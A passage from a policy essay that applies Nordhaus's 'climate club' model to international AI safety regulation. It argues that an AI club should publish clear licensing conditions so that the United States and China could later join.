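In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) modelled how a club might draw in reluctant countries. Its members agree to cut emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Without a penalty for outsiders, only agreements to do very little were stable, because each country preferred to leave the cuts to others. Even quite small tariffs could sustain a large club with ambitious cuts. This is encouraging for AI in one respect, since safety also benefits countries that contribute nothing to it. But unlike a climate club, an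 AI club would depend on an outsider for technology that its hospitals and businesses use every day. Penalizing the United States would restrict members' access to the best models, and some might leave before any new country joined.

A club could instead make joining later as easy as possible by publishing the exact conditions on which it would accept an outsider's licences, covering the dangers to test for and the powers a regulator must have. Members of Congress who wanted a federal law would then know what it had to contain for a single approval to give American developers access to the club's markets. Those developers might lobby for the law, as German carmakers once supported strict exhaust limits they already met. The conditions would also give China a specific offer to accept or reject, although the club's members would have to apply them honestly if China met them.
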